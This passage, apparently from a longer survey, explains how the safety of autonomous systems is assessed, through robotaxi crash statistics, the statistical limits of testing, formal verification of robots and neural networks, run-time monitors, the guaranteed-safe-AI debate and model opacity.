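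The result can be used without knowing how often each fault causes a failure, but doubling the time in use only halves the limit on the failure rate. For a system with 100 faults, bringing the limit down to one failure per billion hours would take 37 billion hours of use. Bishop accepts in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that limits derived from testing are in practice not low enough for avionics.

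Real programs show the same slow progress. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which the average time between failures rose from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. The total test time rose much faster, from 22 times the average to 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

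Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% over six measured stages of repair. If the trend line they fitted held all the way to the aviation standard, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The N/(et) limit also assumes that each repair removes its fault and adds no new one. If engineers wrongly believe they have removed a fault that causes one failure per 1,000 hours, that fault alone causes failures at 27 times the limit for all hundred faults. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which has had no time to cause a failure and be found. After 1,000 hours, the limit for that fault is 1/(e × 1,000) per hour, ten times the limit for the hundred old faults together. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that most models of improving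 software assume perfect repairs or average out the effects of bad ones. They warned that people working on safety-critical software can't ignore bad repairs, because there is no limit to how much less reliable one could make a program.

A change of use has a similar effect. The rate at which each fault causes failures depends on how the system is used, so a million hours of operation in dry weather provide little evidence about a fault that is triggered only by rain. For software that has learned its behaviour from examples, it isn't clear what N would be, because retraining can change how the software responds to many situations at once.

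### Waymo's record

Waymo's driverless taxis have covered almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock called for. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
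|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that US law requires it to file, and anyone can download the data. The figures for human drivers come from police records. Waymo's analysts adjust them for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, and raise the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. The analysts leave out freeways, where the taxis have driven too little for a comparison. They cannot yet adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

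Chance cannot explain the difference in injuries. The figures imply that Waymo had about 180 crashes with an injury, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Crashes with a serious injury or death are rarer, about three for Waymo against 58 for human drivers, but chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference too. Even a fleet expected to have only eight such crashes would have three or fewer just 4% of the time.

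At least two people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo car with nobody driving. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, and a second vehicle then struck the rider. The Waymo didn't drive into anyone in either crash, but a fair count has to include both, because the death rate for human drivers also includes crashes in which a driver was hit through no fault of their own.

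With two deaths, Waymo's fleet would need 578 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 national rate, and it has driven 271 million. Over that distance, human drivers at the national rate would cause about three deaths on average, and two or fewer 43% of the time. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because its fleet hasn't driven enough miles.

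There is still good reason to expect fewer deaths. Cars that rarely injure anybody seriously probably kill fewer people too, and the taxis don't speed or have drivers who could be drunk. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence could support a prior belief, but its weight depends on how realistic the company's simulation is.

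Outside checks have mostly found that Waymo's taxis have fewer crashes or insurance claims than human drivers. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that the taxis had roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers last year. The reinsurance company Swiss Re looked at insurance claims instead of police records. Waymo reports that over 3.8 million miles, Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and compared the taxis with all cars and with recent models, which have better safety equipment. Even compared with the recent models, the taxis had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

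Swiss Re worked with Waymo on these studies, so they are not fully independent. Quartz reports calls for more outside evaluation and the objection that the taxis drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. That restriction limits where the results apply, so a city council in a snowy place should take the objection seriously. But it does little to explain a fivefold difference in injuries on the roads where the taxis drive.

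### Tesla's smaller record

Tesla's taxi service in Austin shows how little a short operating record can establish. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine crashes between July and November 2025 in about 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. American drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, and perhaps one every 200,000 if unreported crashes are included. Each Tesla also carried an employee who could intervene.

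Nine crashes is a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from one crash in about 29,000 miles to one in about 120,000. Even the lowest rate in that range is worse than the human figures. The larger doubt is whether the automated and human figures count the same events. Operators of automated cars have to report very minor contacts, and Tesla's nine crashes include a collision with an animal and another that happened while reversing, which human drivers may never report to anyone.

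The record supports almost no conclusion about injuries. Jacobs mentions one crash with a minor injury, which is compatible with any rate from 0.05 to 11 per million miles. Both Waymo's rate and the human rate in Austin lie well inside that range. Tesla also removed most of the description from the reports it filed, so outsiders can't judge whether the software, the employee or another driver was responsible. A bigger sample won't fix that, because engineers elsewhere can't tell what to repair from a count of crashes whose causes are redacted.

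### Software that keeps changing

Every calculation of this kind assumes that the car stays the same, but companies revise the software continually. Waymo's figures pool all the versions it has used without a driver. The company explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers studying earlier safety devices also pooled versions, even across manufacturers. Pooling is a sensible way to measure what the service has done so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the version that passengers will ride in tomorrow.

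Zhao and colleagues calculated how much weaker an old version's evidence becomes when engineers doubt that it applies to a new version. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show parity with human drivers, given the 90% prior confidence described earlier. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles to show the same. If they are 99% sure, it needs another 19 million, and if they are 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. With that much doubt, most of the old evidence counts for very little. The same figures hold for taking an unchanged car to a new city.

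According to Waymo (2026), its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would take over a year to cover 275 million miles on one version. At the present rate, the fleet has two or three injury crashes a week, so the company would probably notice within a few weeks if a new version tripled that rate. It might take years to notice a tripled death rate if the injury rate stayed the same.

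Developers can't avoid the problem by following the trend in safety-driver takeovers. California requires companies to report how often a human safety driver takes over from the software, and these "disengagements" have become rarer as the technology improved. Zhao and colleagues advise against using them as a measure of safety. Some drivers take over when nothing is wrong, and others miss real dangers that happen to pass without a crash. As the software gets better, drivers may also trust it more and watch it less, so they take over less often even when they should. The trend also averages over many updates, so the latest update could be much worse than the one before it, and developers couldn't tell from the trend until something failed.

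### Hazards that appeared in service

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers cases in which a car works as its designers intended but still causes harm because its design or sensors are not good enough for the situation. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | The car is safe | The car is unsafe |
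|---|---|---|
| **Developers know the scenario** | It stops at a red light, as in many tests | Low sun is known to blind a camera |
| **Developers don't know it** | Nobody thought of a street parade, but the car waits | Nobody thought of a kind of flood that looks like wet road |

Developers are supposed to reduce both known and unknown hazards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can address a known hazard by improving the car or by keeping it out of situations where the hazard arises. They first have to search for unknown hazards through simulation, analysis and driving.

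Robotaxis keep supplying examples that the search had missed, or had not dealt with. Engadget reports that Waymo issued a recall in 2026 after several taxis drove into flooded streets, and another because taxis had driven into closed roads and construction zones. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred vehicles that could fail to recognise smoke, after one of them drove into the scene of an emergency. Waymo's taxis have also broken the rules about school buses. (In the United States, traffic must stop while children get on and off.)

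The developers presumably didn't know, or had misjudged, how their own cars would behave on flooded streets or around children getting off buses, though both hazards are common knowledge. A list of hazards can therefore look complete even though some of the situations it marks as safe are not.

None of these hazards appears in the crash rates. A taxi that passes a stopped school bus adds to the injury count only if it hits a child, so a company's cars could do this every week for years while its record stayed excellent. Waymo's comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the taxi. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation which found that Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered dozens of injuries last year, such as sprains and whiplash, often because the car had braked hard for debris that wasn't there. The driverless record excludes those injuries, although they happened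 in the course of producing it.

Floods also undermine the assumption that each mile is independent of the others. A storm reaches every taxi in a city on the same afternoon, and all of them run the same software. In Wuhan, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road at once. A hundred human drivers would each judge a flooded underpass separately, and most would turn round. If the taxis share a fault, ten million dry miles may provide very little evidence about the first wet day, when the taxis may fail together.

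The same uniformity makes repair quicker. A recall of this sort usually means new software for every car, so after a flood catches one taxi in Phoenix, the company can update its taxis in Atlanta before a flood there. At an average of 20 miles per hour, which is a guess, Waymo's fleet would complete a million hours of driving in about five weeks, and a fault that occurs once in a million hours would have a good chance of appearing within months. The company still has to recognise the fault, which is harder for an illegal pass than for a crash, and the repair has to work. The search also takes place in live traffic, among people who never agreed to take part. Regulators can limit how many of them are exposed by approving a fleet in stages, but the drawbacks of waiting for more evidence are a reason not to make those stages too slow.

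## What formal verification proves and what it leaves open

Road testing finds faults only in situations the cars happen to meet, and it exposes the public to those faults. In principle, formal verification avoids both problems. Engineers describe the machine mathematically, write down what it must never do, and have a computer check every situation the description allows.

### A robot at a doorway

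Take a hospital robot that carries medicines between wards and must never enter a doorway while somebody is standing in it. Model checking is the most automated way to prove this. The engineers start with a model of the robot and its surroundings. Theirs contains three yes-or-no facts: whether the robot is in the doorway, whether a person is, and whether the robot's memory records the way as clear. They also list the moves that can change these facts. A waiting robot can look at the doorway and update its memory, and it can go in if its memory records the way as clear. A person can step in or out while the robot is waiting. (The engineers assume that nobody walks into a doorway that has a robot in it.)

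Next they write the property in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time:

G ¬(robot in doorway ∧ person in doorway).

G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The model checker starts at the initial state and follows every possible move from each state it reaches until it finds no new states. In this case it finds a counterexample, a sequence of moves that breaks the rule.

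| Move | Doorway | Robot's memory | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty | Not clear | Waiting |
| The robot looks | Empty | Clear | Waiting |
| A person steps in | Occupied | Clear | Waiting |
| The robot goes | Occupied | Clear | In the doorway |

The robot acted on an outdated observation. A tester could watch it for weeks before anyone stepped into the doorway between the robot's look and its move. The engineers change the design so that the robot looks and moves in a single step. It no longer needs to remember what it saw, which leaves four possible states. From "robot waiting, doorway empty", the checking program can reach "robot waiting, doorway occupied" and "robot in the doorway, no person", and both lead only back to the first state. The program never reaches the fourth state, with the robot and a person in the doorway together, so it reports that the property holds.

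A robot that never moved would pass this check too. Fisher and colleagues give the example of an air traffic control program that keeps aircraft apart by grounding all of them. So the engineers also have to specify what the robot should achieve, for instance that it eventually gets through if the doorway stays empty.

Each yes-or-no fact in a model doubles the number of possible states, so 30 facts allow about a billion states and 100 facts about 10³⁰. Model checkers can process many states together, but it is still easy to write a model that is too large for them. Theorem proving, in which an expert constructs a proof and a program checks it, can handle some of these larger problems. However, it takes much more skill than model checking, and a failed attempt doesn't produce a counterexample showing what went wrong.

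### When the proof holds and the robot fails

Suppose the robot's sensor works by bouncing light off objects, and a visitor's dark coat reflects too little of it. The sensor reports the doorway as empty, and the robot drives into the visitor. The proof contains no mistake, but in the model the sensor is always right about whether a doorway is empty, so no state in the model represents this failure.

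If the engineers add wrong sensor readings to the model, the checker will quickly find a counterexample in which a person is in the doorway, the sensor reports it empty and the robot drives in. Rewriting the decision rule can't remove this counterexample unless the new rule stops the robot from ever moving, because the robot has no other information. If the sensor misses one person in 10,000 and the robot comes to 200 occupied doorways a day, it will drive into somebody about once every 50 days. Repairing the timing fault did not change that rate.

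In *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Luckcuck (2021) calls the difference between a design-time model and the real world the "reality gap". Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification and the system suit the real world. Luckcuck cites the software engineer Barry Boehm, who informally summarized verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" The doorway proof is good evidence that the system meets its specification, but it doesn't show that the specification or the system suits the real world.

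### Proving what the system chooses

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster responded to this difficulty by proving something narrower. They separate the low-level control of motors and steering from the decision-making, which they write as a "rational agent", a program with explicit goals, intentions and beliefs. A belief in this sense is just a stored statement, such as "the doorway is occupied". The property for the hospital robot becomes

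G ¬(robot enters ∧ B(doorway occupied)),

where B marks a belief. A model checker can give the agent every combination of beliefs, true and false, and examine what it chooses each time. The resulting proof doesn't depend on the quality of the sensor. It also doesn't show that the robot will never hit anybody, only that it will never choose to enter a doorway it believes to be occupied.

This narrower claim has some advantages. Engineers can check the agent's actual code, so they don't have to worry that a description of it is inaccurate, although the check may be slow. They can also find out why the system made a choice. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the speed limit with one that speeds because it believes this is the best way to avoid an accident. Both cars behave the same way, but only the first clearly needs a repair, such as a better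 map or sign reader. German law at the time forbade speeding even to save a life, so a regulator might disagree about the second car. If the hospital robot hits somebody after its choices have passed the check, the engineers can concentrate on its sensors, its motors and their own assumptions about people.

Fisher and colleagues proposed a certification framework in 2020 that divides the decision-making further, giving three layers in all. Their examples come from flying.

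| Layer | Example | Methods that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | An autopilot keeps an aircraft steady | Theorem proving about the control equations, run-time monitoring, testing |
| Rules | The aircraft follows the rules of the air | Model checking, theorem proving, static analysis, run-time monitoring, testing |
| Principles | Airmanship, the judgement a pilot needs when no rule fits | Model checking of the agent's code, and monitors that block unethical actions |

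Model checking suits the rules layer because rules mostly deal with separate cases. Static analysis, which scans code for common bugs without running it, also suits this layer. The reactions layer involves continuously varying quantities such as speed, so to use model checking there, engineers must either simplify the system heavily or use special numerical techniques. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer. Some machines hardly need that layer, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, which can switch off when it is in difficulty.

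Proofs about separate layers don't automatically combine into a proof about the whole machine. Leahy and colleagues give the example of the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". To follow it, a vehicle has to detect the pedestrian from sensor signals, decide to stop, and then brake. Engineers describe each of these steps in different terms.

Writing the properties to verify is another bottleneck. In *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) found that new kinds of autonomous system often lack requirements clear enough to verify. Existing rules are little help because they are meant for people and leave out what people already know. For example, no rule tells a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the licences people need for the same job, then adding the abilities and common sense that examiners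 take for granted.

### Verifying ethical rules

Some researchers have tried to verify the principles layer by turning ethics into rules that a program can follow. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent with an "ethical policy", a ranked list of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". If every available action breaks some principle, the agent takes the one the ranking treats as least bad. A falling drone would land on a pile of rubbish rather than a parked car, and on the car rather than a pedestrian.

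A model checker can work through the possible combinations of actions and prove that an agent never takes a worse-ranked action when a better one is available. The proof doesn't establish that the ranking is right, so people still have to judge that. It also doesn't check the outside components that label each action with the principles it would break. If those components miss a child behind some rubbish, a drone could land there even though the proof is valid.

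A strict ranking also ignores how severe each harm is. Taken literally, it would have the drone destroy a row of houses to spare one person a bruise. Designers could give each harm a numerical weight instead, but they would have to justify the weights. Designers must also supply judgements that no human needs to be taught. Charisi and colleagues mention the "Cake or Death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether killing people or baking them a cake is the ethical choice.

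Other researchers have machines learn ethics from examples. In one system that Charisi and colleagues describe, each example contains two actions, one more ethical than the other, both graded for features such as harm and respect for autonomy. The system then derives a general rule, which may go wrong in situations unlike the examples. With a written ranking, a hospital's staff and patients can at least debate it before the robot is deployed, and a proof shows that the agent's choices will follow the ranking they agree on.

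### Networks that learned their behaviour

These methods work best on decisions that follow written rules. Much of the software in autonomous systems, especially for vision, consists of neural networks that learned their behaviour from examples. A network has no rules that engineers can read, but it is still a formula, so they can prove things about its outputs.

In a common design, each artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Here is a tiny network that works out how strongly a robot should steer, y, from its distance off the centre line, x, which lies between −1 and 1:

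a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose the engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method is to calculate limits for each neuron separately. Since a and b each lie between 0 and 1, this shows only that y is at most 2. The limit is too loose because a and b can't both be 1 at once. The verifier then splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, b is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, a is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds for all of the infinitely many values of x.

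A network with n such neurons may need up to 2ⁿ cases. In 2017, researchers introduced Reluplex, a method that splits cases only when it has to, and tested it on 45 networks designed to advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, which would allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest that used the same networks and allowed only 116 seconds for each check.

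Size alone is a poor guide to what verification can do. The largest network in the 2026 contest, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tasks for VGG-16 range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and that the single-pixel tasks are far easier. The paper also describes tasks for transformers, the design behind today's large language models. Because transformers are so hard to verify, the researchers who proposed these tasks used only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while large language models commonly have billions.

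The properties researchers can prove also depend on what the inputs mean. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so a property can refer directly to danger. For example, engineers could require that the network always advises a turn when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph, so for image networks researchers usually prove a weaker property, that the network gives the same correct answer for every image that differs only slightly from a particular photograph.

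Even this weaker property is hard to prove. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to make such proofs easier. They allowed each colour value in a small photograph to change by up to 2 steps out of 255.

| Network | Correct on ordinary photographs | Proved correct under small changes | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 84% | 66% | 7% |
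| Wider | 85% | 60% | 14% |

The wider network is slightly more accurate, but the verifier could prove less about it. It may be no less robust, because many of the undecided cases may be safe. Training for larger changes lowers accuracy a lot. Networks trained for changes of 8 steps recognised only about 57% of ordinary photographs, so a company that insisted on provable networks might deploy a robot with less accurate vision.

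The changes these proofs cover are also small by the standards of a working robot. One set of tasks in the contest involves indoor robots whose cameras move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera mounted five centimetres too high is off by 5,000 times that distance.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs too. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. It also includes problems with known answers to catch verifiers that give wrong answers. A subtler problem is that most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, while computers round them.

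### Monitors and simpler controllers

Engineers who can't verify a complicated controller can sometimes use a simpler system to supervise it. A run-time monitor checks the machine's behaviour against a property while the machine is in use. Fisher and colleagues point out that detecting a violation is not enough when even one, such as a collision, would be unacceptable. The monitor therefore has to act before a violation occurs. It lets the complicated controller drive only while a simpler controller could still stop the machine safely, and otherwise switches control to the simpler one.

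For instance, suppose that the hospital robot travels at 1.5 metres per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and has a monitor that checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every tenth of a second. If the obstacle is standing still, the robot needs

v²/2a + vt = 1.125 + 0.15 = 1.275 metres,

where v is its speed, a its braking and t the time between checks. A monitor that hands over whenever the obstacle is nearer than this will prevent the collision, however badly the complicated controller behaves. The engineers only have to prove things about the monitor and the brakes. Luckcuck recommends this general approach, in which the rest of the system is built to contain the failures of learned components.

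The proof still assumes that the floor gives the robot enough grip. If spilled water halves its braking, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop and will reach the obstacle at about 1 metre per second. The monitor also depends on sensing, and if it shares the sensor that misses dark coats, it will miss them too. If a second sensor also missed one person in 10,000, but for unrelated reasons, the chance of both missing the same person would be one in 100 million. Thick smoke might defeat both at once, in which case the second sensor would not help.

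The engineers must also choose a safe fallback, a task Leahy and colleagues call "non-trivial". A hospital robot can usually stop, though it might block a corridor in an emergency. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and the robotaxis that stopped in the road in Wuhan became a hazard.

### Uncertainty and context

Leahy and colleagues identify two main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems. The first is uncertainty, mainly the epistemic kind, which is why the doorway proof failed. Even an initially accurate model can go out of date, sometimes because the machine itself changes its surroundings. For example, once staff get used to the hospital robot, they may start stepping into doorways in front of it, which the engineers assumed nobody would do. Many autonomous systems also keep an internal picture of their surroundings, and it isn't clear how to verify that this picture is correct.

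Rough models can still be useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a robot showed 33 bugs in a field test, and engineers could reproduce all but one of them in a crude simulation. But the engineers already knew which bugs to look for, so the study doesn't show how many they would have found by starting with the simulation.

The second obstacle is context, meaning the legal, ethical and social side of a situation. With ordinary software, designers could deal with most of this in advance, but an autonomous machine makes choices with legal and ethical consequences while it runs. A care robot that correctly works out that a patient needs help still has to choose how to explain this, whether to press a reluctant patient and whether to involve a relative. It is hard to see how an engineer would express the right choices as a property to follow G, the temporal logic operator for "always".

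Topcu and colleagues conclude that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so its authors should state what it doesn't guarantee. They would like such arguments to adapt as conditions change. Leahy and colleagues imagine a system that updates its own verification, but add that someone would then have to verify the part that does the updating.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

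*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless proposes extending this kind of proof to very capable AI systems. The proposal has the same three parts as the doorway proof, on a much larger scale. A "world model" describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The paper argues that tests alone can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

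The guarantee requires someone to understand the world well enough to write the world model. Nobody needs to understand how the AI works inside, since a verifier could check each proposed action against that model.

The model of the world is the obvious weak point. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, even in principle. Harm from a chatbot's advice, for example, depends on many facts about whoever follows it. They also doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable to people.

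One of their replies is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. That is true, and written assumptions are easier to challenge. But a proof about driving, unlike a road test, requires someone to list everything that can happen on a road.

They also argue that an AI dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which it could do only if accurate world models are possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could build one they can check. An accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous system.

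For human behaviour, they suggest that the model should allow a range of actions and the verifier should show that the system is safe for all of them. This works if the range is sensible. If pedestrians might do anything, including jumping in front of a car at the last moment, no moving car is safe. The engineers have to rule some behaviour out, as they did when they assumed nobody would walk into a doorway with a robot in it.

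A formal guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will stay safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, a proof covering that hour guarantees about a 96.5% probability that the robot stays safe.

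That may be too weak for a hospital. To limit failures to one in a million hours, ε would have to be about 1 in 36 billion. If the only evidence for ε is that the model has been right so far, the 3/r rule from road testing applies, and the engineers must watch about 108 billion steps without an error. That takes three million hours, the same as testing the robot without a proof. The proof saves time only if there is other evidence for the model, such as well-established physics, or if the engineers can reuse their observations. Strictly speaking, new software needs a new road test, but observations of how people behave in doorways may still apply, provided the software doesn't take the robot into situations the model covers badly.

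Later reviews suggest that learned world models are not yet good enough. *World Models* (2024) concluded that the most recent ones still had too many safety problems for uses such as robotics. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions. These conclusions don't refute Dalrymple and colleagues, who rank black-box learned models near the bottom of their scale and prefer models that human experts have fully audited. But they accept that people may be unable to write such models by hand for very complex surroundings.

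Small versions of the approach already exist. Kaulen and colleagues describe a task in which a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. There are far too many possible images to check, so researchers attached a second network that generates the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check the steering for whole ranges of those numbers. The second network serves as the world model, and the proof covers only the views it can generate.

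Other tasks in the contest cover every state within set limits, but their systems have only two to six variables. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate world models by hand where the surroundings are known or controllable, as for some aircraft controllers. The hospital could make its surroundings more controllable by giving the robot its own corridor and locking the doors while it passes. The proof would then be much stronger, and the robot's working conditions would be closer to those of a caged welding arm.

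## Looking inside learned systems

A hospital can simplify its robot's surroundings by locking a few doors, but the robot's vision network stays as hard to understand as before. The engineers chose the network's design and training photographs and can print out every number inside it, but they can't tell which numbers make it miss a dark coat. A system is opaque when people, sometimes including its makers, cannot trace its behaviour to reasons or causes they can follow.

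### Where opacity comes from

Learned software is only one cause of opacity. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, lists several others, using driverless cars as his example. He thinks many of them are inherent in designing a machine that will act later, when its designers are not there.

A machine's body can affect how often it has accidents. Héder imagines two cars with identical software, one bright yellow and one pale grey. Pedestrians notice the grey car later, so it has more accidents, although the designers never treated paint as part of the driving system. A maker who compares the accident records can find this problem and restrict the colours. But every design leaves countless details like this open, and nobody can deduce in advance which ones matter.

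The designers of a driverless car must also settle its decisions beforehand, for situations they can only partly foresee, while a human driver decides on the spot. Simulation and road testing narrow this gap in knowledge but don't close it. Some of the gap comes from the training data, since a car that learns from its owners' driving learns from people who can afford it, in the countries where it sells well. That part is probably the easiest to fix, because the maker can collect data elsewhere.

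Emergent behaviour arises between the layers of a machine. Héder describes a working system that plays perfect tic-tac-toe with DNA molecules. Its strategy holds only while the chemistry works, but contains nothing about chemistry. If such a computer steered a vehicle into an acidic place, it could ruin its own reactions without being able to detect this from within. Ordinary chips have a milder version of the problem. They slow down when hot, so a car may recognise the same pedestrian less well on a hot afternoon. Engineers can measure this effect and guarantee a minimum performance, but they can't predict exactly how far the car will exceed it at a given moment.

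Tacit knowledge is skill that its holder can't put into words, such as a cyclist's balance. Héder thinks all the knowledge in today's robots is tacit. Research on the insides of networks tries to make that knowledge explicit.

The last cause is other people. A pedestrian may jump the same way the car swerves, and a vandal may put stickers on a road sign that make a network misread it. Researchers can study pedestrians to estimate how likely they are to jump each way, but study helps less with vandals, who can change methods after each repair.

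Héder suggests testing systems with people to find out which ones they feel able to predict. But people may feel able to predict a machine and still be wrong, so such tests would need to compare their predictions with what the machine then does.

### Tested accuracy without an explanation

Doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Some bioethicists conclude that doctors should be able to use opaque software in the same way. If trials show that a program diagnoses a disease more accurately than the alternatives, a hospital that chooses a simpler, less accurate one will miss cases it could have caught. Doctors' own judgements are often opaque too, and harder to test.

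Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than those in the comparison group. Structural engineers can rely on theory because they know nearly everything that keeps a bridge up, but doctors rarely know that much about a disease.

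Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than a black box. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. A model with three rules, which use only age and the number of past crimes, predicts this equally well. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a judge can't easily tell how much any error changed the score.

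Readable models can also become more accurate because people can see what is wrong with them. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the records and reprocessing the data.

Rudin is equally critical of explanations that engineers add afterwards, usually by building a simple model that imitates the opaque one. An imitation that matches 90% of the original's outputs is wrong about the other 10%, and even one that matches them all may depend on different facts. The news organisation ProPublica built an imitation of COMPAS that used race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Its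 scores could still differ between races, but to correct this, a court would have to know which facts produced the difference. Heat maps, which mark the parts of a photograph a network relied on, have a similar weakness. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and arrests. The individual pixels in a photograph mean little on their own. She accepts that deep networks brought large gains in computer vision and that readability is harder to define there, but argues that designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. A delivery robot could probably have a readable rule for when to stop, but its pedestrian detector is likely to remain a network that nobody can read line by line.

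### When conditions change after the test

In a well-known case, researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it was more accurate than the alternatives. But it also predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where most recovered.

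| Patients | Usual treatment | Deaths with usual treatment | Deaths in an ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | Intensive care | 5% | 15% |
| Without asthma | Ordinary ward | 10% | 10% |

The network has learned the third column correctly, and a test on another thousand patients from the same hospital would confirm it. But if the hospital then used the predictions to decide who needs intensive care, and moved the "safer" asthma patients to an ordinary ward, deaths among them would rise from 50 to 150 per thousand. The test record contained no sign of this because no asthma patient in it had been treated in an ordinary ward.

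Defenders of tested accuracy reasonably reply that the hospital should not have used the network to allocate beds, because it predicted deaths under standard care and nobody had tested it for allocation. They want regulators to approve each system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, as they approve a drug for particular conditions, and to check it again as practice changes. They also warn that a readable model can mislead, since a doctor who sees that asthma lowers the predicted risk may conclude that asthma itself protects patients.

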